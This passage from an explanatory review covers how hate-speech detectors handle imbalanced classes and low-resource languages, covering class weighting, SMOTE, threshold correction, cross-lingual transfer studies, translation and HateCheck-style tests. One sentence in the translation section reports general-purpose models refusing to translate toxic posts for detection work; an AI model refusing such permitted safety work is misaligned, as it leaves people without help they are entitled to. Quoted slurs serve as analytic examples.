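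At least one widely used system has scored an entire language too high. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) used Google's Perspective API to score German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English machine translations. The median score was 0.132 for the German originals and 0.012 for the translations. Scores for Italian tweets barely changed after translation, so the gap probably isn't due to translation softening insults. On average, a platform would have moderated about four times as many tweets in German as in translation.

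Uneven class ratios may not be the cause. Google did not publish the model's inner workings. A few exact values made up more than 10% of all German scores, which suggests a technical fault. The case does show that a language-wide shift can occur even when data for that language is plentiful.

Research on dialect suggests that such associations are hard to remove once they are in the data. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried several training methods meant to stop detectors from associating African American English with toxicity. The methods had limited success, and correcting the labels worked better.

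### How little a small test set can show

A skewed ratio also makes a detector's failures hard to measure. Suppose researchers label 2,000 posts in a language, 5% of them abusive, and set aside 10% for testing. The test set then has about ten abusive posts. A detector that catches eight has a recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 94% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). In another language, a detector that catches six of ten has an interval of 31% to 83%. The gap of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

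The same test measures the false-positive rate more precisely because it includes about 190 harmless posts. If the detector wrongly flags four of them, the rate is 2%, with an interval of roughly 1% to 5%. Researchers could therefore rule out a false-positive rate of 20%, but they would know little about whether the detector misses a tenth of the abuse or half of it.

Adding harmless posts to the test set would not make the estimated miss rate more precise. With 450 abusive test posts, a recall of 80% would have a confidence interval of 76% to 83%, but finding that many by random sampling would require labelling about 9,000 posts for the test alone. The interval would also account only for random sampling error, so if the researchers found their abusive posts by keyword, recall on abuse that contains no keyword could be far lower.

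### Correcting the ratio

#### Class weights

During training, a model adjusts itself to reduce a quantity called the loss. For one post, the usual loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Class weighting multiplies the loss of each post by a weight that is larger for rarer classes:

weight of class c = N / (K × n)

Here N is the number of training posts, K the number of classes and n the number of posts in class c. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) gives an example with 72,771 posts, of which 13,097 are toxic. The weights are 2.78 for toxic posts and 0.61 for the others, so a mistake on a toxic post counts about 4.6 times as much as a mistake on a non-toxic one. The two classes then have equal total weight, and the model behaves roughly as if trained on a balanced dataset. In the 1:19 example, the score of 0.34 would rise to about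 0.91.

Class weights cannot supply wording that is missing from the data, and they magnify any oddities in the few examples available. In *Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026), the weight for the rarest Swahili label, polarisation over gender or sexuality, reached 48. If an annotator wrongly gave a post that label, the error would count 48 times.

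#### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the influence of posts that the model already classifies confidently. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, invented it for finding objects in images, where a detector may examine 100,000 locations that are nearly all background. The formula is:

focal loss = −w × (1 − p)^γ × log(p)

Here w is an optional class weight, and γ (gamma) controls how much the loss shrinks for easy examples. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. At that setting, an example whose correct class gets a probability of p = 0.9 has a loss 100 times smaller than with γ = 0.

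Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of 1,900 harmless posts and 0.3 for each of 100 abusive ones. With the ordinary loss, the harmless posts contribute 200 to the total and the abusive posts 120, so the easy majority has more influence on training. With focal loss and no class weights, the harmless posts contribute 2 and the abusive posts 59.

Focal loss emphasises mislabelled posts as well as difficult ones, because the model gives both a low probability. It also doesn't clearly outperform simple class weights. In early experiments with the Urdu system *MUTEX*, class weights gave an F1 of 60.0% and focal loss 59.4%, though the imbalance was mild, with 72% of the text fragments non-toxic.

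#### Resampling

Developers can also balance the data by oversampling or undersampling. With 100 abusive posts and 1,900 harmless ones, oversampling would include each abusive post 19 times, and the model may memorise them. Undersampling would keep all 100 abusive posts and discard 1,800 harmless ones, including many that use words such as *aboki* innocently.

SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates artificial examples. It treats each example as a list of numbers, picks a rare example a and one of its nearest neighbours b in the same class, and places a new one at a random point between them:

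new example = a + λ × (b − a), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Each post must first be converted into a list of numbers, and the midpoint between the lists for two threats may not match any sentence a person would write.

Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity recommend SMOTE as a way to make hate speech detectors fairer to under-represented groups, but evidence from other fields is less encouraging. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) report that in independent studies SMOTE's benefits shrink when researchers compare it with a strong model and a tuned threshold. They also estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting off the test set. Artificial training examples may then derive from test examples, which inflates the test results.

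Resampling can also distort scores. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the posts that it scores near 0.8 are abusive. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured the average gap between scores and actual frequencies on five datasets. The gap was 0.052 without resampling, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. On the most skewed dataset, with a ratio of 70:1, undersampling increased the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to having only about 50 training examples left. However, the control experiment also used a balanced set of about 50 examples, so it cannot separate the effect of too little data from that of the change in training odds, which Bayes' rule predicts would cause a large gap on its own.

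Developers can recalibrate a detector by fitting its scores to the frequencies in a fresh set of labelled examples. Doing so cut the gap for SMOTE to 0.021. For abuse detection, those examples would need to contain abuse at its natural rate, which most datasets do not. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of medical risk prediction, advises against routine rebalancing where probabilities matter, because adjusting the threshold can often catch as many cases without distorting the probabilities. These calibration findings come from tabular data, and text detectors may respond differently.

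#### A threshold for each language

A platform can leave the model alone and correct its scores afterwards. It multiplies the odds from the detector by the ratio of the odds it wants to assume to the training odds:

corrected odds = detector's odds × (target odds / training odds)

For the post that scored 0.34, the detector's odds are 10/19. Dividing these by the training odds of 1/19 and multiplying by the target odds of 1 gives corrected odds of 10, or a score of 0.91. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes an equivalent method, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share from the model's raw score for that class. A model's learned odds may differ from those in its data, for instance because its developers used class weights. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore estimates the learned odds by averaging the model's predictions.

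Correcting the same imbalance twice can make a classifier favor the rare classes too much. In an experiment with images in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), adding balanced sampling to a correction of the scores raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 47.2% to 45.0%. In an abuse detector, the equivalent mistake would turn a 1:19 ratio into an effective 19:1, and the detector would flag many harmless posts.

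Developers can also choose thresholds by trial, keeping the value that gives the best macro-F1 on a validation set, a group of labelled posts held back from training. Oguntade did this for each type of polarisation, and the best English score rose from 0.245 to 0.464, but the English score on the contest's official test data was only 0.341. Oguntade attributes the drop to differences between the datasets, but the thresholds may also have fitted the validation posts too closely. The rarest English label had 72 examples in all, which leaves about 14 for validation.

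Correcting scores by formula avoids that search but assumes that the wording within each class is the same in training and in use, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) explains. Training data collected by keyword search breaks this assumption because it includes only abuse that contains the listed words. Setting a separate threshold for each language also requires the platform to identify the language of each post, which is difficult when people mix languages.

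### Finding more abuse to label: TiALD

Collecting more varied abusive posts gives a detector new examples to learn from, which reweighting cannot do. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) introduces TiALD, a Tigrinya dataset built this way. The researchers gathered 4.1 million YouTube comments and trained software to place words that occur in similar contexts close together. Starting from a short list that included insults, common words, party names and religious terms, they repeatedly added each word's nearest neighbours until they had 8,728 words. They then chose 15,000 comments that covered every word at least twice, and added 5,000 random comments as a control.

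Nine native speakers labelled 13,717 comments from this pool. Of the comments chosen by word, 65.2% were abusive, compared with 14.3% of those chosen at random. At the random rate, the annotators would have had to label about 54,000 comments to find the dataset's 7,680 abusive ones. Selecting by word also produced a more varied vocabulary than searching with existing lists of toxic words. The team did not train a detector on an equally large random sample, so how much the method improves detection is unknown.

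The test set has 450 abusive and 450 harmless comments. TiRoBERTa, a small model built for Tigrinya, did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.87 and nearly equal F1 scores for the two classes. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-4o scored 0.71 with no labelled examples in its prompt, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 0.59 with none to 0.79 with four. The much smaller LLaMA-3.2 3B labelled 96.9% of comments abusive when it had no examples. Newer general-purpose models have since overtaken these.

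The training set was balanced between abusive and harmless comments, but not across topics. Only 564 of its 12,317 comments concerned sexism, and TiRoBERTa's F1 for recognising that topic was 0.32. It rose to 0.46 when the model was trained to classify abuse, sentiment and topic together.

TiRoBERTa's published scores imply that it caught 385 of the 450 abusive test comments and wrongly flagged 55 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate was therefore 14%, its false-positive rate 12% and its precision 88%. If those error rates held for a random sample of comments, 14.3% of which are abusive, precision would fall to about 54%, meaning nearly half the comments it flagged would be harmless. Actual precision could be higher, because the harmless comments in the test set may be harder to classify than typical ones.

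## Can a language with few examples learn from the others?

Labelling posts is slow and expensive, so developers often try to borrow examples from languages that have more of them. In cross-lingual transfer, a detector learns from labelled posts in one language and then classifies posts in another. Borrowed examples help most when a language has almost no labelled posts of its own. However, some ways of mixing languages make a detector worse for speakers of the languages with few examples.

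### How one model serves many languages

Transfer between languages is possible because a language model can learn from ordinary text in many languages before developers train it on labelled posts. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-R, a model that learned from web text in 100 languages by predicting hidden words from the rest of the sentence. It uses one vocabulary of 250,000 word fragments and one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for all 100 languages. Words used in similar ways tend to get similar internal representations, even across languages. Training the model on labelled English posts therefore also changes how it scores a Malay post with a similar meaning.

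The languages also share a limited number of parameters, so adding more leaves less capacity for each. Conneau and colleagues added languages to a model of fixed size and tested how accurately it judged whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. They named this effect the "curse of multilinguality" and found that it was weaker in larger models.

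Training favours languages with more data because it reduces the total loss over all posts. Suppose a pool has 72 English posts for every Malay one. Training would favour an adjustment that lowers the loss by 0.01 on each English post and raises it by 0.5 on each Malay post, because the combined reduction on the 72 English posts is 0.72, which is more than the increase on the Malay post.

More recent work suggests that a large language harms the others mainly by displacing their text from the training data. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on general text in 30 languages. When they fixed the total amount of text, performance on the other languages fell once English exceeded about 40% of it. When they kept the amount of non-English text constant and added English, performance on the other languages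 did not fall, even with English at 60% of the total. They also compared English with Russian as the main source for Slavic languages. The two worked equally well until the smaller languages' own text became very scarce, when Russian worked slightly better. A mixture of both worked best.

### Sampling small languages more often

Developers can reduce the imbalance by drawing examples from small languages more often than their size would imply. A common rule makes a language's share of training proportional to its size raised to a power, alpha:

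share of language i = nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + … + n_K^α)

nᵢ is the number of examples in language i, and K is the number of languages. When alpha is 1, each language's share of training matches its share of the data, and when alpha is 0, all languages get equal shares. The table shows the results for the English and Malay corpora described earlier, which have 360,494 and 5,014 posts, if training still uses 365,508 posts in total.

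| Alpha | English posts per Malay post | Malay share of training | Average uses of each Malay post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 1.4% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 4.8% | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 21.7% | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 36 |

At an alpha of 0.3, the value Conneau and colleagues chose for XLM-R, training uses each Malay post about 16 times and draws English posts about a fifth less often. As with oversampling a rare class, the model may memorise the repeated posts. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which uses the same rule for speech recognition in Chinese dialects, warns that giving every dialect an equal share risks overfitting the smallest datasets.

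How much extra sampling to use depends partly on whose errors the developers care about. In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition project covering more than 1,600 languages, low-resource languages did by far the worst without extra sampling and best with equal shares. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports the same trade-off in a language model, but its developers made the opposite choice and decided against extra sampling, because high-resource languages mattered more to them. Moving from an alpha of about 0.7 to 0.3 improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.55 to 3.22 in their low-resource category, but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 in one high-resource language. Neither project tested abuse detection.

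### What happened when researchers pooled 14 languages

The most direct evidence on hate speech comes from Bokaei and colleagues. They trained LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, separately on labelled posts in each of 14 languages. They then tested each resulting detector on all 14 languages, which produced 196 macro-F1 scores, each averaged over five runs.

A few detectors did about as well on another language as the detector trained on it. The Urdu-trained detector scored 0.85 on Hindi, the same as the Hindi-trained one. On Persian, detectors trained on Arabic and Indonesian scored 0.80 and 0.79, against 0.80 for the Persian-trained detector and 0.56 for the English-trained one. Other pairs did worse than random guessing, which would score about 0.50. The Bengali-trained detector scored 0.42 on German, and the Chinese-trained one scored 0.38 on Arabic.

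From the matrix, Bokaei and colleagues picked out five clusters of languages that transferred well to one another:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

They then compared three ways of combining languages. The first pooled all the training posts. The second took 1,000 hateful and 1,000 non-hateful posts from each language. The third pooled only the languages in a cluster. The table gives their reported macro-F1 scores, with changes from single-language training in brackets. One point is 0.01.

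| Language | Training posts | Own language only | All posts pooled | 2,000 posts from each | Cluster only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 (+2) | 0.96 (0) | 0.97 (+1) |
| French | 7,483 | 0.94 | 0.96 (+2) | 0.94 (0) | 0.96 (+2) |
| Spanish | 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 (+5) | 0.92 (+2) | 0.96 (+6) |
| German | 9,008 | 0.90 | 0.94 (+4) | 0.93 (+3) | 0.95 (+5) |
| Turkish | 9,010 | 0.90 | 0.92 (+2) | 0.91 (+1) | 0.90 (0) |
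| Urdu | 9,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 (+3) | 0.87 (+2) | 0.90 (+5) |
| Indonesian | 9,005 | 0.82 | 0.84 (+2) | 0.83 (+1) | 0.85 (+3) |
| Arabic | 9,005 | 0.91 | 0.87 (−4) | 0.89 (−2) | 0.93 (+2) |
| Chinese | 4,950 | 0.75 | 0.72 (−3) | 0.76 (+1) | 0.78 (+2) |
| Korean | 3,065 | 0.75 | 0.71 (−4) | 0.73 (−2) | 0.75 (0) |
| Hindi | 4,171 | 0.85 | 0.73 (−12) | 0.81 (−4) | 0.90 (+5) |
| Bengali | 9,007 | 0.79 | 0.66 (−13) | 0.69 (−10) | 0.83 (+4) |
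| Persian | 2,060 | 0.80 | 0.64 (−16) | 0.67 (−13) | 0.83 (+3) |
| Malay | 3,403 | 0.78 | 0.62 (−16) | 0.63 (−15) | 0.80 (+2) |

Pooling all the data raised scores in seven languages by an average of 2.9 points and lowered them in the other seven by an average of 9.7. English gained 2 points, while Persian and Malay lost 16 each. Two smaller models from Google's Gemma family showed the same pattern, with losses of 9 to 14 points in Persian, Hindi, Bengali and Malay.

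This happened even though the "imbalanced" pool was only mildly unequal. Bokaei and colleagues had already cut English to 9,000 posts, so the largest training set, Turkish, was 4.4 times the size of the smallest, Persian. Results could be worse at the 72:1 ratio between the full English and Malay corpora, which the experiment didn't test.

A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Bengali lost 13 points despite contributing as many posts as English. All the Persian training posts stayed in the pool, yet the model did much worse on Persian than when trained on Persian alone. Something about the other languages' posts must have interfered with what the model learned from the Persian ones. Possible causes include different definitions of hate speech and similar words with clashing meanings.

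Giving each language an equal share of the training data recovered only part of the losses. Bokaei and colleagues write that balanced training gave small gains for most lower-resource languages, but their table shows losses of 15 points in Malay, 13 in Persian, 10 in Bengali and 4 in Hindi. Balancing also cut the pool from about 97,000 posts to 28,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equal shares. English went from 9,000 posts to 2,000, which may be why its gain disappeared. Persian is a clearer case because it contributed about 2,000 posts both times. Its share of the pool rose from 2% to 7%, but it recovered only 3 of the 16 points it had lost.

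Cluster training raised twelve of the fourteen scores. The scores for Korean and for Turkish, which belongs to no cluster, stayed the same. The average gain was 2.9 points, smaller than the 5.6 given in the paper's text. Bokaei and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the clusters from the same matrix of results, so the gains confirm a pattern already visible in the data and don't predict how a new language would fare.

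One check left each language out of its cluster's training data and then tested the detector on that language. Scores were surprisingly high. A model trained on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian reached 0.93 on Arabic without any labelled Arabic, beating a detector trained on Arabic. Yet in the replication with the newer Gemma model, no detector trained on just one of those three languages scored above 0.71 on Arabic. The check also uses lower baseline scores for Hindi (0.80) and Bengali (0.70) than the main table does (0.85 and 0.79). Compared with the main table, leaving out the local data lowers the score by 2 points for Hindi and 6 for Bengali. There is good evidence that clusters help when they include local labels, but only weak evidence that they help without them.

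Similarity between languages predicts transfer only moderately. The transfer score had a correlation of 0.46 with grammatical and family similarity, 0.35 with overlap in the years when researchers collected the posts, and −0.19 with difference in dataset size. Persian, Arabic and Indonesian belong to three different language families but transfer well to one another. From reading examples, Bokaei and colleagues hypothesize that shared religious and political themes explain this. Similar collection methods or annotation habits could also explain it.

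### Why taboo words transfer badly

In these experiments, detectors trained on one language were best at recognising hatred in another when it was explicit. The Persian-trained detector recognised a French post that combined a death wish with a racial insult. The Spanish-trained detector caught crude insults against feminists in Chinese but missed a sneer that relied on the story of a Tang emperor. The Urdu-trained detector often missed sarcasm in Bengali that the Bengali-trained detector caught.

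Swearing causes the opposite error, because a phrase can contain a crude word without attacking anyone. Nozza (2021) tested this in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, using mBERT, an earlier multilingual model, on tweets in English, Italian and Spanish. "Zero-shot" means that the detector saw no labelled posts in the test language. For hatred of immigrants, transfer between Italian and Spanish worked fairly well. For hatred of women, transfer was much worse. On Italian tweets, a detector trained on Italian scored 0.81, while one trained on English scored 0.45 and one trained on Spanish scored 0.34.

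The main reason was a handful of Italian curses. Italians say *porca puttana*, literally "pig" and "whore", the way English speakers say "damn it". In one harmless tweet, someone used it while asking how the hell anyone could break a washing machine. A detector trained on English and Spanish correctly classified only 9 of the 294 Italian test tweets with such expressions (3%), while one trained on Italian got 291 right (99%). The multilingual model had learned what the separate words mean, and it had learned from its labelled examples that insults to women are hateful, but it had no English or Spanish examples to show that Italians use the two words together as a general curse.

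On a platform, these errors would cause over-removal. A local slur with an innocent literal meaning would cause under-protection for the same reason. For example, a detector would not learn the hateful use of the Swahili word *madoadoa* ("spots") from labelled English posts, however many it was given.

Nozza confirmed the explanation by removing the tweets with these expressions, which raised the score for transfer from Spanish to Italian from 0.34 to 0.63. Adding 1% of the Italian training tweets, about 25, to the English and Spanish data raised the score on Italian from 0.44 to 0.66. The original failure was so large partly because the researchers had found the tweets by searching for insulting keywords. The curses appeared in 29% of the Italian test tweets and 78% of the Spanish ones, surely far more than in ordinary posts. Nozza also tested XLM-R, which had the same underlying problem.

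### How many local labels does a language need?

If 25 tweets can make such a difference, a language may not need hundreds of thousands of labelled posts. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) measured how detection improves as local labels are added. They trained detectors on 10 to 2,000 posts in each of five languages, using ten random samples at each size. Some detectors learned only from these local posts, while others first learned from 20,000 English posts, including a set that annotators had written to fool detectors.

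The table gives macro-F1 with 20, 200 and 2,000 local posts. The last column shows how the detectors trained first on those adversarial English posts did on Multilingual HateCheck. This test set has about 3,000 cases per language, covering different kinds of hate as well as harmless posts that resemble it.

| Language | Local posts only (20 / 200 / 2,000) | English first (20 / 200 / 2,000) | English first, on HateCheck (20 / 200 / 2,000) |
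|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.50 / 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.82 / 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 0.46 / 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.76 |
| Italian | 0.40 / 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.63 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.80 / 0.75 |
| Arabic | 0.48 / 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.50 / 0.31 |
| Hindi | 0.47 / 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.33 |

Detectors improved most with the first 200 labelled posts in the target language. In Italian, going from 20 to 200 posts raised the score by 33 points, while the next 1,800 added only 6. English examples helped when posts in the target language were scarce, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by 200 posts, and at 2,000 the detectors trained without English did as well or better.

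Röttger and colleagues summarised the trend with a regression:

macro-F1 = β₀ + β₁ × ln(N)

N is the number of local labels, β₀ the starting level and β₁ the slope. Doubling N adds β₁ × ln(2) whatever the value of N, so going from 100 labels to 200 would bring the same gain as going from 1,000 to 2,000, with a tenth as many new labels. In Spanish, each doubling added an estimated 5.5 points with local posts only and 2.5 after English training. The true curve flattens faster than the formula predicts. Between 200 and 2,000 Spanish posts, the predicted gain is 18 points, but the actual gain was 12.

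A flattening curve may only mean that a detector has learned what it can from that dataset. The HateCheck scores support this reading. In Arabic and Hindi, detectors trained on more local posts did better on test posts from the same dataset but much worse on HateCheck, where they ended up labelling nearly everything harmless. The Arabic posts came from searches about conflict between Islamic sects, and the Hindi ones from hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. These two datasets also had the smallest hateful shares of the five, 22% and 12%, which probably contributed to the poor HateCheck results. Röttger and colleagues advise labelling a small set first, checking what more labels would add, and collecting posts in several different ways.

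The same problem complicates the results from Bokaei and colleagues. Their test posts came from the same datasets as the local training posts, so some of the 16 points that Persian lost in the pool may have reflected familiarity with one dataset's topics and annotators. That familiarity wouldn't protect anyone on a real platform. Testing the pooled detectors on independently collected Persian posts would show how much of the loss it explains.

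Besides those 200 posts, Röttger and colleagues set aside 500 labelled posts for choosing among versions of a model and 2,000 for testing in most languages. A team starting from nothing would need to label those as well, or accept that it can't tell how well its detector works. The five languages also have plenty of ordinary text for a model to learn from. A detector for Wolof or Quechua may need more labels to reach the same score because the model has learned from less text in those languages.

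### Retrieving, translating and generating examples

Researchers have since looked for ways to get more from a few local labels. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) started with models trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, and in effect asked them whether a post implies that it is hateful. This worked much better than training directly on a few local posts. It outperformed an initial round of training on English hate speech only when the English posts were a poor match for the test posts.

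#### Retrieval

Another approach picks out the examples in other languages that are most similar to the local ones. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, built a pool of 265,671 labelled posts, two thirds of them in English. A multilingual model turned each post into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that posts with similar meanings lay close together. For each labelled local post, the system added the nearest posts in other languages to the training data, after removing duplicates. A local threat against migrants might bring in similar threats written in Italian and German.

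The table shows macro-F1 averaged across the eight languages tested: Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The last column gives results for the approach of Röttger and colleagues, with whichever of three English datasets worked best.

| Local labels | Local posts only | With 2,000 retrieved posts | 20,000 English posts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
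| 50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

With 20 local labels, retrieval added 12 points, and with 2,000 it added about 1. Retrieval did no better on average than training on English first, but it needed a tenth as many borrowed posts and no search for the right English dataset. Adding more retrieved posts could also lower the score. In Turkish with 2,000 local labels, adding 20,000 lowered it from 0.89 to 0.77, presumably because the foreign examples outweighed the local ones.

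Retrieval has the same weakness that Nozza identified. The posts in other languages that most resemble an Italian curse may be real insults to women, labelled hateful. A system can also retrieve examples when it judges a post, without retraining. Mnassri, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *RAG and Recall*, do this for English, French and Arabic by giving a language model relevant labelled posts and Wikipedia passages. New local examples could then take effect as soon as someone adds them to the collection.

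#### Machine translation

Platforms can also translate each post into English and use an English detector. In the Meta study *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tested this in 17 languages. They measured the chance that a detector scores a random toxic post above a random harmless one. By this measure, the best translation system beat off-the-shelf detectors trained on a different kind of data in 13 of 16 languages, but it beat detectors trained on the same kind of local posts in only 3 of 7.

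This helps explain an older result that seems to contradict it. Das, Banerjee and Mukherjee (2022), in *Data Bootstrapping Approaches to Improve Low Resource Abusive Language Detection*, found that translating posts from Indian languages worked worse than transferring a multilingual model, because translation errors made abusive posts sound milder. Translators have improved since then, but the result also depends on what translation is compared with, because it is a reasonable substitute when local data is missing but often a poor one when that data exists.

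A good translator can prevent false alarms caused by curses. If it renders *porca puttana* as "the hell", the English detector's input no longer contains a word for a prostitute. A literal translation would keep that word and cause a false alarm. It would also turn a slur such as *madoadoa* into "spots", which hides the abuse from the detector.

Translation may widen the gap between languages. Bell and colleagues found that its advantage over direct detection grew with the amount of web text in a language and with the quality of the translation. Their languages ranged from Amharic, with about 280,000 web documents, to Russian, with 605 million, so Russian speakers would gain more from translation than Amharic speakers. Still, translating first can work better than asking a general-purpose model to judge the original text, as it did for the small model Llama 3.1 8B in 6 of 7 lower-resource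 languages. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* cites a similar finding for three South Asian languages.

General-purpose models used as translators sometimes refuse to translate toxic posts, which are the posts a detector is meant to catch. Training Llama further on translation reduced refusals in every language. It also improved detection in 11 of 17 languages, mostly the better-resourced ones, but could make it worse in the others.

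#### Synthetic examples

Language models can also write new training examples. *PersonaHate* (2026) uses eight models to write hate speech against 34 identity groups from the viewpoints of 2,285 invented speakers. Varying the speaker and the target should make the examples less repetitive than those from a single prompt. It could also supply examples of attacks on groups that a keyword search missed.

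There is little evidence on how well generated examples work for abuse detection in low-resource languages. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) cites a study in which generated examples trained better classifiers than machine-translated ones, but the task was commonsense reasoning, not abuse detection. In the Indian languages that Das and colleagues studied, synthetic examples helped up to a point, and further training on real labelled posts then brought steady gains. A model trained on little Tigrinya slang is unlikely to produce the insults that Tigrinya speakers use, and its training data won't include a coded phrase that people adopted last month. Native speakers would have to check the generated examples, which reduces the labour saved.

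#### Using transfer to choose what to label

Examples from other languages can also help annotators find posts worth labelling. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, used a detector trained on Persian, Arabic and Indonesian posts to choose half of the 1,000 tweets it sampled from each year between 2013 and 2022. It took 50 tweets from each tenth of the detector's range of scores for likely hatred. Annotators therefore also read tweets that the detector had scored as unlikely to be hateful, and could find hatred it had missed. Tweets the detector got wrong can then be used as training examples before such mistakes affect anyone's posts.

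## How do current detectors compare across languages on tests checked by native speakers?

The best open detectors do much worse in Arabic, and in Hindi typed in Latin letters, than in English and eight other languages. This was the main result when Sabadin and colleagues ran five systems on short messages that native speakers had written or checked. In a separate test in Southeast Asian languages, the strongest general-purpose models showed smaller gaps.

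Tests checked by native speakers are uncommon. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), a survey of multilingual test sets, found that only about 35–40% of the combinations of dataset and language involve native data, and that the least-resourced languages rely mostly on translated tests. A translated test measures how well a detector handles translations, which may lack the slang, spellings and insults that people use.

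### Functional tests

A functional test is harder to pass by learning patterns specific to one dataset. It uses short messages, each written to check one ability, and pairs hateful messages with harmless ones that share wording. In HateCheck, the English suite, "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful and "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless. A detector that reacts only to the word "queer" will label both the same way and get one wrong.

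*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to ten more languages, with 36,582 cases, about 70% of them hateful. Native-speaking experts adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, and chose target groups to suit each language, such as lower-caste people in Hindi. Templates produced 89% of the cases. The template "I hate [group]", for example, yields one case for each group. Three native speakers then reviewed every case. The harmless cases include swearing about the weather, denials such as *Je ne déteste pas les blacks* ("I don't hate Black people"), and counter-speech, which quotes or mentions a hateful remark to condemn it.

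Röttger and colleagues trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Its macro-F1 in Spanish was 0.85 on held-back tweets but 0.70 on the suite's functional cases, which revealed weaknesses that ordinary testing had missed. The model accepted 81% of positive statements about protected groups in Italian, but only 40% in Hindi, for which it had no labelled examples. In Arabic, for which it also had none, it wrongly flagged 90% of the messages that referred directly to a hateful remark in order to condemn it. A platform that removed the posts this model flagged would take down many by people arguing against hatred.

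### Five open systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested newer systems on the same ten languages and on English HateCheck. They measured the share of harmless look-alikes that each system flagged, such as counter-speech, denials and friendly mentions of a group, and the share of implicit hate that it missed. Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults, such as a remark that a street was pleasant until certain people moved in. Each language had 138 to 145 implicit cases and 882 to 973 harmless ones, though in most languages the researchers ran the guard models on only a sample of about 418 harmless cases.

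The simplest system used a word list, HurtLex, to flag any message containing a listed offensive word. The next was a toxicity classifier built on XLM-R. The other three were guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is harmful. Companies mainly use them to screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers.

Two of the guard models, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, are Qwen3Guard models. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), their developers trained them on 1.19 million examples and used machine translation to extend the examples to 15 more languages. The models label each text safe, controversial or unsafe. Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe" as a flag, because counting "controversial" too would have flagged 78–85% of the harmless cases in ten of the eleven languages.

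Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained the third guard model, presented in *PolyGuard*, on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including all eleven in the experiment. About three quarters of the examples are machine translations of an English dataset, and the translations keep the English labels.

The first number in each table cell is the percentage of harmless cases flagged, and the second is the percentage of implicit hate missed. Lower is better for both.

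| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
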